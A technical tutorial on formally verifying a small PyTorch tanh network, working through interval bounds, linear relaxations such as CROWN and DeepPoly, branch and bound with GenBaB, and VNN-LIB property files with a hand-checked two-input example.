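# Formal verification of a small tanh network trained in PyTorch: what can be proved and where the methods stop scaling

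## The network, the property and the proof

Formal verification of a neural network is a mathematical proof that the network's output meets a stated condition for every input in a stated region. The approach comes from formal methods in software engineering, which model a program and its requirements and then use an algorithm to check whether the program meets them. Training sets the numbers inside a neural network, but once training has stopped, the network is a fixed sequence of arithmetic steps. Bollig (2026) argues in the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* that the same kind of proof is therefore possible. The requirement is often the harder part to state. Nobody can define in formulas which pictures show a dog, so verification checks narrower statements, for instance that a small change to a picture never changes its label.

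A fully connected network with three layers and tanh units is about the smallest object on which the whole subject is visible. It computes

y = W₃·tanh(W₂·tanh(W₁·x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

where x is the list of input numbers and y the list of outputs. Each W is a matrix of weights, each b a list of offsets known as biases, and tanh acts separately on every number in its list. The number that enters a tanh unit is that unit's pre-activation. The network has two hidden layers of tanh units and a linear output layer, hence three weight matrices. Authors count layers differently. Bollig's definition gives three for this network. Everett (2021), in the tutorial *Neural Network Verification in Control*, counts hidden layers only and would write L = 2, and a drawing that shows the inputs as a column of their own has four.

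In PyTorch, a widely used open-source library for machine learning, the definition takes a few lines:

```python
import torch
import torch.nn as nn

net = nn.Sequential(
    nn.Linear(784, 100), nn.Tanh(),
    nn.Linear(100, 100), nn.Tanh(),
    nn.Linear(100, 10),
)
```

These sizes suit the textbook task of classifying handwritten digits. The input is a 28 × 28 greyscale image, or 784 pixels, and the output is one score for each of the ten digits. The first layer has 784 × 100 weights and 100 biases, or 78,500 parameters. The second has 10,100 and the third 1,010, for a total of 89,610. The difficulty of verification depends less on this total than on the 200 tanh units, which are the only nonlinear parts of the network. Multiplying by a matrix and adding a bias is a linear step, so a verifier (a program that tries to prove a property or to find an input that breaks it) can carry linear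 bounds through it without losing precision.

### Tanh, and why ReLU is easier

The formula on PyTorch's *Tanh* page is tanh(z) = (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ)/(eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ). Its graph is an S-shaped curve that always rises, passes through the origin and stays between −1 and 1. The slope is 1 − tanh²(z), which is 1 at z = 0, about 0.42 at z = 1, about 0.07 at z = 2 and below 0.01 beyond z = 3, so a unit with a large pre-activation of either sign behaves almost like a constant.

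The bounds on tanh are enough to prove a limit on each output. Every unit in the second hidden layer lies between −1 and 1, so for any input image, output i differs from its bias by at most the sum of the absolute weights in row i of W₃. With a hundred weights of size 0.1, this gives a band 20 units wide, which is too wide to settle much.

Most work on verification has concentrated on a different unit, ReLU, which returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. If the lower and upper limits on a ReLU unit's pre-activation are both negative, the unit is the constant 0. If both are positive, it passes its input through unchanged. In either case the unit is exactly linear, so a verifier can represent it without any loss of precision. Only a unit whose limits straddle zero needs further work, and the verifier can split it into a negative and a positive case. A ReLU network with 200 hidden units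 has at most 2²⁰⁰ combinations of signs, and the whole network is linear within each combination. The number of combinations is huge but finite, and mixed-integer programming (optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers) can solve such problems exactly. Everett adds that the solve times are often prohibitive for networks of reasonable size.

Tanh is not linear on any interval. If a unit's pre-activation lies between 1 and 2, replacing the curve with the straight line between its end points gives a maximum error of about 0.043. Splitting the interval at 1.5 reduces the maximum error to roughly 0.015 on the first half and 0.007 on the second. Further splitting shrinks the errors by a factor that approaches four per halving, but no finite number of splits brings them to zero. It is also not obvious where to split, because tanh has no natural splitting point like ReLU's kink at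 zero. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) introduced GenBaB, which computes good splitting points in advance and stores them in a lookup table for use during verification.

Verifying robustness for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) states that verification is at least as hard for smooth units such as tanh, and that its exact complexity class for them is an open question. According to *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026), a robust, slightly relaxed version of the problem is NP-complete for tanh networks. The paper also cites results by Wurm showing that the exact version is harder for several smooth units, at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities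 has a real solution. The examples it lists include the exponential and arctan, but not tanh.

### What a property is

A property is a statement that the output satisfies a given condition for every input in a given region. Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet*, split it into a pre-condition, which defines the region, and a post-condition, which defines the permitted outputs. The table lists the main kinds of property, where f is the network and g is one time step of a physical system the network controls.

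| Kind | Statement to prove | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Output range | l ≤ f(x) ≤ u for all x in the region | A suggested acceleration stays within limits |
| Local robustness | The class with the highest score at x₀ keeps it for every x within distance ε of x₀ | Slight noise never changes the digit read |
| Monotonicity | Raising one chosen input never lowers f | Higher income never lowers a credit score |
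| Limit on sensitivity | The change in f is at most L times the change in x | Sensor error moves the output only so far |
| Stability | V(g(x)) < V(x) everywhere except at the rest point | A pendulum settles upright |
| Safety over time | From every permitted start, no state up to time T is unsafe | A car keeps its distance for ten seconds |

The V in the stability row is a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that is zero at the rest point and positive elsewhere. If every step lowers V, the system must approach the rest point. Output range and local robustness concern a single run of the network, while monotonicity and sensitivity compare two runs on different inputs. Stability and safety over time also require a model of the car or the pendulum, and any error in that model carries over to the guarantee.

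### Why testing is not enough

A test evaluates the network at one point, and a continuous region contains infinitely many. The gaps between tested points can hide a failure even in a tiny network. Two tanh units are enough to build the function

tanh(k(x − a) + 1) − tanh(k(x − a) − 1)

which rises to about 1.52 at x = a and is practically zero everywhere else. With k = 10⁹ the bump is only a few billionths wide. A million evenly spaced tests between 0 and 1 will miss it unless a happens to lie almost exactly on one of them.

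Trained networks seldom contain weights of a billion, and if the network's sensitivity had a known limit, a fine enough grid of tests would amount to a proof, because the output could not change much between neighbouring points. But that limit is itself a statement about the whole region, so it has to be proved first. The grid also quickly becomes too large to test as the number of inputs grows. Just two values per pixel for the digit network make 2⁷⁸⁴ images, about 10²³⁶. Random sampling gives a weaker guarantee. If n independent random tests all pass, one can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in n inputs drawn in the same way would fail. This limits the overall failure rate but does not rule out failure on the particular input that an attacker chooses or a sensor happens to produce.

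Testing can refute a property with a single failing input, and verifiers make use of this. The tool described in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) usually starts by searching for such an input. It follows the gradient towards a violation from many starting points, staying within the permitted region, and attempts a proof only if the search finds nothing.

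### Three answers, and two words for quality

A verifier either proves the property, finds a counterexample (an input inside the region whose output breaks the condition), or returns "unknown", often because it ran out of time. Different tools report a proof as "verified", "holds" or "unsat", and a counterexample as "falsified", "violated" or "sat".

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always ends with a definite and correct answer. A program that answers "unknown" to everything is sound but useless, so the annual neural network verification competition, VNN-COMP, rewards definite answers and penalises wrong ones heavily. Under the rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown"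 earns nothing and a wrong answer loses 150. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to substantiate it, because the organisers can check the proposed input by running the network on it.

Incomplete verifiers typically bound the output once, using approximations of the curved units. Complete verifiers add branch and bound, which splits an undecided problem into smaller ones and bounds each of those until none remains open. For a tanh network, the splitting can go on forever if the property is F(x) > 0 on a closed box and the minimum of F there is exactly zero. If the minimum is positive, say 0.01, splitting eventually pushes the approximation error below 0.01 on every piece, and the proof succeeds. If F dips below zero, it is negative on a whole patch because F is continuous, and a fine enough search finds a point in that patch. ReLU networks avoid the problem, at least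 in exact arithmetic, because their list of sign combinations is finite. In practice, a time limit usually ends the search first. Li and colleagues call their branch-and-bound stage a complete verifier, but they run it under a time limit and report an inconclusive result when the limit expires.

### From PyTorch to a verifier

The shortest route stays inside Python. auto_LiRPA is a library that takes an ordinary PyTorch module and computes guaranteed limits on its outputs by bound propagation, that is, by carrying limits through the layers. Following its *Quick Start*, the call for one image x0, stored as a 1 × 784 tensor, looks like this:

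```python
from auto_LiRPA import BoundedModule, BoundedTensor, PerturbationLpNorm

wrapped = BoundedModule(net, x0)
noise = PerturbationLpNorm(norm=float("inf"), eps=0.01)
lb, ub = wrapped.compute_bounds(x=(BoundedTensor(x0, noise),), method="backward")
```

For each of the ten scores, `lb` and `ub` are lower and upper bounds that hold while every pixel stays within 0.01 of its original value. If the lower bound for the predicted digit exceeds the upper bounds for the nine others, the network is locally robust. Everett's formulation is sharper because it bounds the nine differences between scores directly, and scores can rise and fall together. A call like this one returns only the bounds and does not report whether the property holds. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which came first in VNN-COMP 2026, builds on the same library and adds branch and bound and a search for counterexamples. It also accepts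 a PyTorch module, takes the property as Python inequalities, and lists tanh among its supported operations.

The other route goes through files that any competing tool can read. ONNX, the Open Neural Network Exchange format, stores the network, and two statements write the file:

```python
program = torch.onnx.export(net.eval(), (torch.rand(1, 784),),
                            input_names=["x"], output_names=["y"])
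program.save("net.onnx")
```

The exporter uses the random tensor only to determine the shape of the input. PyTorch's *torch.export-based ONNX Exporter* (2025) documents the call. Since PyTorch 2.9, the exporter has by default traced the network into a graph of tensor operations and translated that graph into ONNX. Setting the optional `verify=True` checks the exported model by running it in ONNX Runtime. This is a sensible precaution, but it is another test, not a proof.

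A second file holds the property, in a language called VNN-LIB. Demarchi and colleagues illustrate version 1.0 with an adaptive cruise control network that has hidden layers of 20 and 10 ReLU units and one linear output. A tanh network of the same shape would have 301 parameters. Its inputs are the car's speed, the relative speed of the car in front and the distance between them, and its output is an acceleration that should stay between −3 and 1. In the notation of version 2.0, after an opening line that states the version, the property becomes:

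```
(declare-network cruise
  (declare-input  X real [1,3])
  (declare-output Y real [1,1]))

(assert (and (>= X[0,0] 0.0)   (<= X[0,0] 50.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[0,1] -50.0) (<= X[0,1] 50.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[0,2] 0.0)   (<= X[0,2] 150.0)))
(assert (or  (< Y[0,0] -3.0)   (> Y[0,0] 1.0)))
```

The last line states the opposite of the property to be proved because, by convention, the file describes a counterexample, which is an input inside the region whose output falls outside the limits. A result of "unsat" means that no such input exists, so the property holds. A robustness property for the digit network has the same form but needs 1,568 input bounds, two per pixel, and one final disjunction over the nine wrong digits.

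A verifier checks the property exactly as the file states it and cannot determine whether the engineers meant something else. For example, Demarchi and colleagues give the permitted acceleration as −3 to 1 in their formula but as −1 to 3 in the sentence explaining it.

*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) identifies deeper faults in version 1.0. It had no formal grammar, so tools came to accept incompatible dialects. It allowed only one network with one input and one output, and it could not specify which kind of number a query concerned. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the successor in December 2025, and VNN-COMP first used it in 2026. Version 2.0 has a formal grammar and typing rules, and the whole standard has been encoded in the proof assistant Agda to check that it is consistent. The type `real` in the example explicitly allows the verifier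 to treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, although the running program rounds. Version 2.0 also permits nonlinear constraints and several networks in one query. To check monotonicity, one declares the network twice, marks the second copy `equal-to` the first, and asserts that one input went up while the output went down. Because the copies are declared identical, a verifier can reuse the bounds it finds for one copy on the other.

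Support for version 2.0 is still uneven: every benchmark in the main track of VNN-COMP 2026 came with a version 2.0 file, but some tools used the older format when a file contained constructs they could not handle. A sensitivity limit can also be written using two copies of the network. The format has no notation yet for a network's derivative, which Roy and colleagues mention among the proposals for later extensions.

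## A network small enough to verify by hand

The smallest useful example has two inputs, two hidden layers of two tanh units each, and one output. All biases are zero and every weight is 1 or −1:

a₁ = x₁ + x₂, a₂ = x₁ − x₂, h₁ = tanh(a₁), h₂ = tanh(a₂)

b₁ = h₁ + h₂, b₂ = h₁ − h₂, g₁ = tanh(b₁), g₂ = tanh(b₂)

y = g₁ − g₂

Both inputs range over [−0.4, 0.4]. The hidden weights come from the running example in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019), but that example has ReLU units and a different output layer.

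This network is simple enough to solve exactly, which makes it a fair test of the methods. An identity for the difference of two hyperbolic tangents gives

y = 2·sinh(2h₂) / (cosh(2h₁) + cosh(2h₂))

Because cosh is never below 1, y is at most 2·tanh(h₂) when h₂ is positive, and y is negative when h₂ is negative. The largest possible h₂ is tanh(0.8) ≈ 0.664, so y never exceeds 2·tanh(tanh 0.8) ≈ 1.162. The input (0.4, −0.4) reaches this bound because it makes h₁ zero and maximizes h₂.

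Suppose one specification requires y < 1.5 and a stricter one requires y < 1.19. The network satisfies both, but a verifier has no such identity to use and must prove them from bounds.

### Intervals

Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper limit for every unit, layer by layer. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) writes each interval as a centre μ and a radius r. A linear layer changes the centre to Wμ + b and the radius to |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Tanh is an increasing function, so the limits after a tanh unit are the tanh of the limits before it.

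In the example, every centre is zero. The radius starts at 0.4 and doubles to 0.8 for a₁ and a₂. Tanh reduces it to 0.664 for h₁ and h₂. The next layer doubles it to 1.328 for b₁ and b₂, and tanh reduces it to 0.869 for g₁ and g₂. The output is their difference, so interval propagation yields y ≤ 1.738. This bound is about 1.5 times the true maximum and proves neither property.

No input produces a value near 1.738, because g₁ reaches its upper limit only when h₁ is 0.664, and g₂ reaches its lower limit only when h₁ is −0.664. Interval propagation tracks a range for each unit but ignores that g₁ and g₂ depend on the same h₁. The same problem occurs one layer earlier. h₁ and h₂ can both reach 0.664 only if a₁ = a₂ = 0.8, which would require x₁ = 0.8, outside its allowed range. The true range of b₁ is ±2·tanh(0.4), or ±0.760, but interval propagation gives ±1.328.

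### Two lines around each tanh

To keep track of shared inputs, a verifier can bound each tanh unit by linear functions of its pre-activation instead of by constants. A simple choice uses two parallel lines. If the pre-activation z lies between l and u, let s be the smaller of the slopes of tanh at l and at u. Then

tanh(l) + s(z − l) ≤ tanh(z) ≤ tanh(u) + s(z − u)

The slope of tanh rises up to z = 0 and falls afterwards, so its smallest value on any interval is at one of the two ends. Tanh is therefore at least as steep as s throughout the interval, and tanh(z) − s·z never decreases from l to u. Its minimum is its value at l and its maximum is its value at u, and these two values are the offsets of the two lines. Singh and colleagues prove that their lines are valid in much the same way.

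For a₁ and a₂ the interval is ±0.8, where the slope of tanh is 0.559. The lines are 0.559z ± 0.217. Substituting them into b₁ gives

b₁ = h₁ + h₂ ≤ 0.559(a₁ + a₂) + 0.434 = 1.118x₁ + 0.434 ≤ 0.881

Replacing a₁ + a₂ with 2x₁ is the important step because it cancels x₂, which interval arithmetic could not do. The lower limit is −0.881, and the same argument with x₂ in place of x₁ gives the same range for b₂.

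In the second hidden layer the slope at the ends of ±0.881 is 0.500, and the lines are 0.500z ± 0.266. An upper bound on y needs the upper line for g₁ and, because g₂ enters with a minus sign, the lower line for g₂:

y ≤ 0.500(b₁ − b₂) + 0.532 = 1.001h₂ + 0.532

This time h₁ cancels. (The coefficient is 1.001 because the slope is 0.5004 before rounding.) The upper line for h₂ then leads back to the inputs:

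y ≤ 0.5595(x₁ − x₂) + 0.7491 ≤ 1.197

A single pass proves y < 1.5 without any search. It leaves y < 1.19 undecided, so the verifier would have to return "unknown" for that property.

### Splitting the square

Lines fit a curve better on a shorter interval, so the next step is to split the input square into quarters at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0 and bound y on each quarter separately. The worst input, (0.4, −0.4), lies in the quarter where x₁ is between 0 and 0.4 and x₂ is between −0.4 and 0. There a₁ lies in [−0.4, 0.4] and a₂ in [0, 0.8]. The vertical gap between the lines falls from 0.434 to 0.075 for h₁ and to 0.217 for h₂. The range of b₁ becomes [−0.156, 0.820], the range of b₂ becomes [−0.820, 0.156], and the bound on y is 1.180. The same calculation gives bounds of 0.712, 0.712 and 0.140 for the other three quarters. The largest of the four bounds holds for the whole square, which proves that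 y < 1.19.

Only one quarter is worth splitting further, and cutting it into four lowers the overall bound to 1.168. The three successive bounds exceed the true maximum by 0.035, 0.018 and 0.006.

Interval propagation also succeeds with splitting, but more slowly. Its upper bound is 1.559 after the first cut and 1.394 after the second, so it needs seven boxes to prove y < 1.5, which the linear bounds proved with one. Running the network on (0.4, −0.4) is enough to refute a false property such as y < 1.16.

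When there are more than two inputs, the choice of which side of a box to cut matters. Li and colleagues recommend cutting along the input whose coefficient in the final linear bound, multiplied by the width of the box in that direction, is largest in absolute value. In the example, the coefficients are 0.5595 and −0.5595 and the widths are equal, so the two inputs tie. The main limit is the number of boxes, since cutting every input of the digit network once would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ of them. Verifiers therefore use input splitting mostly when there are few inputs and otherwise split at hidden units.

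### Backward substitution in general

The calculation extends to any size of network. Suppose the expression to be bounded has reached the form c·h + d, where h holds the outputs of a tanh layer, and suppose each unit j has the lines

sⱼz + pⱼ ≤ tanh(z) ≤ Sⱼz + qⱼ

Write cⱼ⁺ for cⱼ if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and cⱼ⁻ for cⱼ if it is negative and 0 otherwise. Then

c·h + d ≤ Σⱼ [cⱼ⁺(Sⱼzⱼ + qⱼ) + cⱼ⁻(sⱼzⱼ + pⱼ)] + d

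Positive coefficients take the upper line and negative ones the lower line. The pre-activations z are an exact linear function of the layer before, so the verifier replaces z by W·h′ + b, where h′ holds the outputs of that earlier layer, and repeats the step until only inputs remain. If each input stays within ε of x₀, the largest value of the final expression c·x + d is

c·x₀ + ε·Σᵢ|cᵢ| + d

Swapping the two kinds of line gives a lower bound. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced this procedure as CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. DeepPoly, built by Singh and colleagues, makes the same substitutions, described in terms of program analysis. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) still lists DeepPoly among the most widely used certifiers of its kind.

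The lines depend on pre-activation bounds, and those have to come from somewhere. The usual answer is to treat each hidden unit as if it were an output and run the same procedure for it, one layer after another. For parallel lines the whole method fits in a few lines of PyTorch:

```python
import torch

def bounds(layers, lo, hi):
    lines = []
    for k, (C, d) in enumerate(layers):
        up = dn = d
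        for (s, p, q), (W, b) in zip(reversed(lines), reversed(layers[:k])):
            pos, neg = C.clamp(min=0), C.clamp(max=0)
            up, dn = up + pos @ q + neg @ p, dn + pos @ p + neg @ q
            C = C * s
            up, dn, C = up + C @ b, dn + C @ b, C @ W
        pos, neg = C.clamp(min=0), C.clamp(max=0)
        u, l = up + pos @ hi + neg @ lo, dn + pos @ lo + neg @ hi
        s = 1 - torch.maximum(l.abs(), u.abs()).tanh() ** 2
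        lines.append((s, l.tanh() - s * l, u.tanh() - s * u))
    return l, u

W, zero = torch.tensor([[1., 1.], [1., -1.]]), torch.zeros(2)
net = [(W, zero), (W, zero), (torch.tensor([[1., -1.]]), torch.zeros(1))]
print(bounds(net, torch.tensor([-.4, -.4]), torch.tensor([.4, .4])))  # ±1.1967
print(bounds(net, torch.tensor([0., -.4]), torch.tensor([.4, 0.])))   # upper 1.1804
```

The code works in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so its results are bounds only up to rounding error.

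Bounding the difference between two scores directly can give a tighter bound than calculating it from each score's separate range. In the ReLU example of Singh and colleagues, the separate ranges allow a difference as low as −1. Substituting backwards from the difference gives a lower bound of 1, which proves that the class cannot change.

Several tangents together would follow the curve more closely than one upper and one lower line per unit. But with two candidate lines for each of p units, one substitution step would produce 2ᵖ possible expressions, so DeepPoly allows only one line on each side. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026) note in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* that, under mild conditions, backward substitution gives the same bound as a linear-programming solver using the same two lines per unit, with much less computation.

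### Which lines to use

Where tanh bends only one way, the two bounding lines need not be parallel. For positive pre-activations, the curve lies above the chord joining its end points and below any of its tangents, so the chord can be the lower line and a tangent the upper one. For negative pre-activations, the roles are reversed. DeepPoly uses the chord but keeps the end slope for the other line. CROWN does not fix the tangent point, and *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) puts it at the midpoint of the interval. If the interval contains zero, CROWN's upper line passes through the left end point of the curve and is tangent to the curve at some positive d, which a binary search finds. Its lower line passes through the right end point and is tangent at a negative d. If the tangent point falls outside the interval, the chord replaces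 the tangent line.

On the interval ±0.8, CROWN's lines are 0.870z ± 0.032. The gap between them is 0.064, about a seventh of the gap between the parallel lines, so one would expect a better bound on y. The table shows the results on the undivided square.

| Lines | Limit on b₁ and b₂ | Limit on y |
|---|---|---|
| None (intervals) | 1.328 | 1.738 |
| Parallel, with the smaller end slope | 0.881 | 1.197 |
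| CROWN's tangents through the end points | 0.760 | 1.339 |
| CROWN's lines to bound b₁ and b₂, parallel lines to bound y | 0.760 | 1.169 |
| Parallel lines to bound b₁ and b₂, then a tuned slope in the second hidden layer | 0.881 | 1.162 |
| True value | 0.760 | 1.162 |

CROWN's lines give almost exact bounds on b₁ and b₂ but clearly worse ones on y. The largest b₁ occurs at a₁ = a₂ = 0.4, close to the point 0.377 where CROWN's upper line touches the curve. The largest y occurs at a₂ = 0.8, where the same line is at 0.728 but tanh is only 0.664. The parallel upper line equals tanh at that point. So the lines that enclose a unit most closely on average need not give the best bound on the output, and a different pair may be best for each quantity.

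α-CROWN therefore treats the slopes as adjustable parameters and improves the bound by gradient descent. Every permitted slope yields a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time without invalidating the proof. Kern and colleagues obtain a valid upper line for any slope m by setting its offset to the largest value of tanh(z) − m·z on the interval. For m between 0 and 1, that maximum is either at an end of the interval or where the slope of tanh equals m, at z = ±artanh √(1 − m), so the computer compares at most four values. They also report that their method starts from better lines for tanh than the hand-written rules in α-CROWN.

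In the example, the best slope for the second hidden layer is 0.662. The upper line then touches tanh at 0.664 and the lower line at −0.664, the values of b₁ and b₂ at the worst input. With h₂ ≤ 0.664 from the parallel lines in the first hidden layer, the bound on y equals the true maximum, and one pass proves y < 1.19 without splitting. A single pass is seldom exact for larger networks. It is exact here because the worst input happens to be a corner of the square, where a linear function also has its maximum, and because one of the two units in the first hidden layer cancels.

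König, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks*, search for good tangent points with far fewer parameters. Their optimiser tunes one starting point and one multiplier for the whole network, and each unit moves its tangent point by that multiplier until the line is a valid bound. On their benchmarks, this raised the average lower bound by 25% over the previous best method.

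*Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification* (Chevalier, Starkenburg and Dvijotham, 2024) derives a formula for the offset of a line tangent to the sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) from the line's slope alone. Varying the slope over its permitted range gives the tightest relaxation that treats each sigmoid separately. The paper leaves other S-shaped functions to future work, but the result extends to tanh because tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1. If the line αz + β lies above σ on an interval, the line 4αz + 2β − 1 lies above tanh on an interval half as wide, and the same conversion works for lines below.

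Their experiments also show the limits of perfecting the lines. Their method, α-sig, started from interval bounds on the pre-activations, while α-CROWN started from tighter ones. On random networks with four hidden layers, α-sig's bounds were up to a third worse than α-CROWN's with five units per layer. With 500 or 1,000 units per layer, they were better, but by at most about 1%.

### What it costs, and why the error grows

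For a network with L weight matrices and n units in every layer, one forward pass takes about Ln² multiplications, and interval propagation takes twice that. Backward substitution for a single quantity also takes about Ln². Bounding the pre-activations takes most of the work, because each of the n units in layer k needs its own substitution through k matrices, or about kn³ multiplications for the layer. Zhang and colleagues put the total at O(L²n³), so the work grows eightfold when the width doubles and fourfold when the depth doubles.

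For the digit network, one evaluation takes 89,400 multiplications and interval propagation takes 178,800. Backward substitution takes about 17 million, or about 190 times as many as an evaluation, nearly all of them to compute the upper and lower limits on the second hidden layer. This is still trivial for a modern processor. In 2018, CROWN took about a minute on one processor core for a network with more than 10,000 units. Optimising the slopes multiplies the work by the number of gradient steps, which was 300 in the tests by Chevalier and colleagues, and splitting multiplies it by the number of boxes.

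Precision is harder to achieve than speed because each layer inherits the errors of the one before. In the two-input network, the parallel lines put b₁ and b₂ within ±0.881, when the true range is ±0.760. This range is 16% too wide, which makes the gap between the next layer's lines 38% larger. With the true range, the same parallel lines would give y ≤ 1.169 instead of 1.197. About four fifths of the final error therefore comes from pre-activation bounds that were already too wide.

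This growth has two causes. First, each unit in the next layer adds up the gaps of all the units that feed it, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight, so a hundred gaps of 0.1 with weights of 0.1 widen the unit's range by up to 1. Second, for a small interval ±c around zero, the gap between the parallel lines is roughly 4c³/3, so doubling the interval's width makes the gap about eight times as large. The gap can't exceed 2, because tanh stays between −1 and 1, but it already reaches 1.93 when the pre-activation bounds are ±3. At that point the lines bound the output hardly more tightly than the range from −1 to 1 does.

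### Bounding several units together

All these relaxations enclose each tanh unit separately, which limits their precision whatever lines they use. This limit is called the convex relaxation barrier. Multi-neuron relaxation overcomes it with linear constraints that involve several units at once.

The example has a constraint of this kind. a₁ and a₂ can each reach 0.8, but |a₁| + |a₂| never exceeds 0.8, so h₁ + h₂ and h₁ − h₂ both stay within ±0.760. Separate limits on h₁ and h₂ cannot express this, because each can reach 0.664. Adding the joint constraints gives the exact ranges of b₁ and b₂, which give the bound of 1.169.

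Finding such constraints by hand was easy for two units, but a layer of 100 units has 4,950 pairs and even more groups of three or more. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, therefore compute joint constraints for only a few units, chosen by the same rules of thumb that other verifiers use to decide where to split. The other units keep their separate lines. With this addition, the verifier Marabou solved 49% more robustness queries on networks for handwritten digits. For tanh networks, the verifier *ERAN* already combines DeepPoly's lines with multi-neuron constraints from a method called PRIMA.

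## Image classifiers with tanh units

Researchers usually test verifiers on image classifiers, and for tanh networks they mostly use the MNIST and CIFAR-10 data sets. MNIST contains handwritten digits with 784 grey pixels each. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of ten kinds of object, such as ships and frogs. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers.

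The property is local robustness. Let fᵢ(x) be the score of class i, and let c be the correct class of the image x₀. The margin is the lead of the correct class over its closest rival:

m(x) = min over i ≠ c of (f_c(x) − fᵢ(x))

The verifier has to prove that m(x) > 0 for every x in which each pixel is within ε of the corresponding pixel in x₀. Because c is the correct class, not necessarily the predicted one, this condition fails at x₀ itself if the network misclassifies x₀.

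The nine differences are linear in the last hidden layer, so they fit into the final weight matrix. For the digit network defined earlier:

```python
c = net(x0).argmax()                       # x0 is correctly classified
D = torch.eye(10)[c] - torch.eye(10)       # row i: score c minus score i
D = D[torch.arange(10) != c]
last = nn.Linear(100, 9)
last.weight.data = D @ net[4].weight.data
last.bias.data = D @ net[4].bias.data
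margins = nn.Sequential(*net[:4], last)
```

If the lower bounds on all nine outputs of `margins` are positive, the network is robust at x₀.

Some authors use the same name for a different property. Shmuel and Katz require that no score change by more than δ. This also keeps the class fixed if δ is less than half the margin at x₀, because the correct score can fall by at most δ and a rival score can rise by at most δ. But a network can violate this requirement without changing the predicted class, for instance when all ten scores rise equally by more than δ. Counts of verified images under the two definitions are therefore not comparable.

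### Splitting at hidden units

Splitting the input square worked well with two inputs, but with 784 pixels, halving the range of one pixel hardly changes any bound because each unit in the first hidden layer takes a weighted sum of all 784. Splitting the range of a hidden unit is more direct because it shortens the interval on which two lines must enclose that unit's tanh.

*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, by Shi, Jin and colleagues, describes GenBaB, a program built around such cuts that is now part of α,β-CROWN. GenBaB first computes an ordinary linear bound on the margin, with tuned slopes. If the bound is positive, the proof is complete. Otherwise, GenBaB creates a pool of subproblems, which at first contains only the original problem. Each subproblem is a list of lower and upper limits for the pre-activations.

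In each round, GenBaB takes a subproblem from the pool and chooses a hidden unit, whose pre-activation z lies between l and u, and a splitting point p. It then splits the subproblem into two halves, one with z between l and p and the other with z between p and u. Every image in the subproblem's region belongs to at least one half, so proving both halves proves the subproblem. GenBaB computes a lower bound on the margin for each half, discards the half if the bound is positive, and otherwise returns it to the pool. The search ends when the pool is empty or the time runs out. GenBaB processes many subproblems at once on a graphics processor and adjusts the number to fit the available memory.

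Besides shortening the interval, splitting at p reduces the set of images each half must cover. The lower half needs to cover only images with z ≤ p, but a linear bound takes its minimum over the whole input region, including images with z > p. The verifier therefore adds the term β(z − p), with β ≥ 0, to the lower bound on the margin. Where z ≤ p, the term is zero or negative, so the bound remains valid. Where z > p, the term raises the bound, so those images lower the minimum less. The verifier tunes β together with the slopes α, which gives α,β-CROWN its name.

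#### Where to cut

The best splitting point for tanh depends on the interval. GenBaB measures the quality of a point p by the area between the upper and lower lines, added over the two halves:

P(p) = ∫ from l to p of (upper₁ − lower₁) dz + ∫ from p to u of (upper₂ − lower₂) dz

For a unit whose pre-activation lies between 0 and 3, with the chord as the lower line and the tangent at the midpoint as the upper line, the area between the lines is 1.22. Cutting the interval in the middle, at 1.5, reduces the total area to 0.316. The best cut, at about 1.13, reduces it to 0.242. This cut is left of the middle because tanh bends most near 0.66 and is almost flat beyond 2, where a single pair of lines fits well.

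GenBaB's lookup table holds the best cut points for a fine grid of pairs (l, u). During verification, GenBaB uses the point stored for the nearest pair, or the midpoint between l and u if the stored point is not valid. Building the table took 55 seconds for a tanh model, and the same table is reused for every image.

#### Which unit to cut

The digit network has 200 candidates and each would produce two halves, so trying them all would take 400 bound computations per round. GenBaB estimates the gain instead. During the initial bound computation, it stores two linear functions of the input image for every hidden unit, one below the unit's pre-activation and one above it. To assess a cut, it works out new lines for that unit's tanh and carries the margin bound back only as far as the unit's own layer:

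m(x) ≥ A·z + d

Here z is the list of pre-activations in that layer. Substituting the stored functions for z gives an expression directly in terms of the pixels, skipping the layers in between. The result is looser than a full computation would give, but good enough to rank the candidates.

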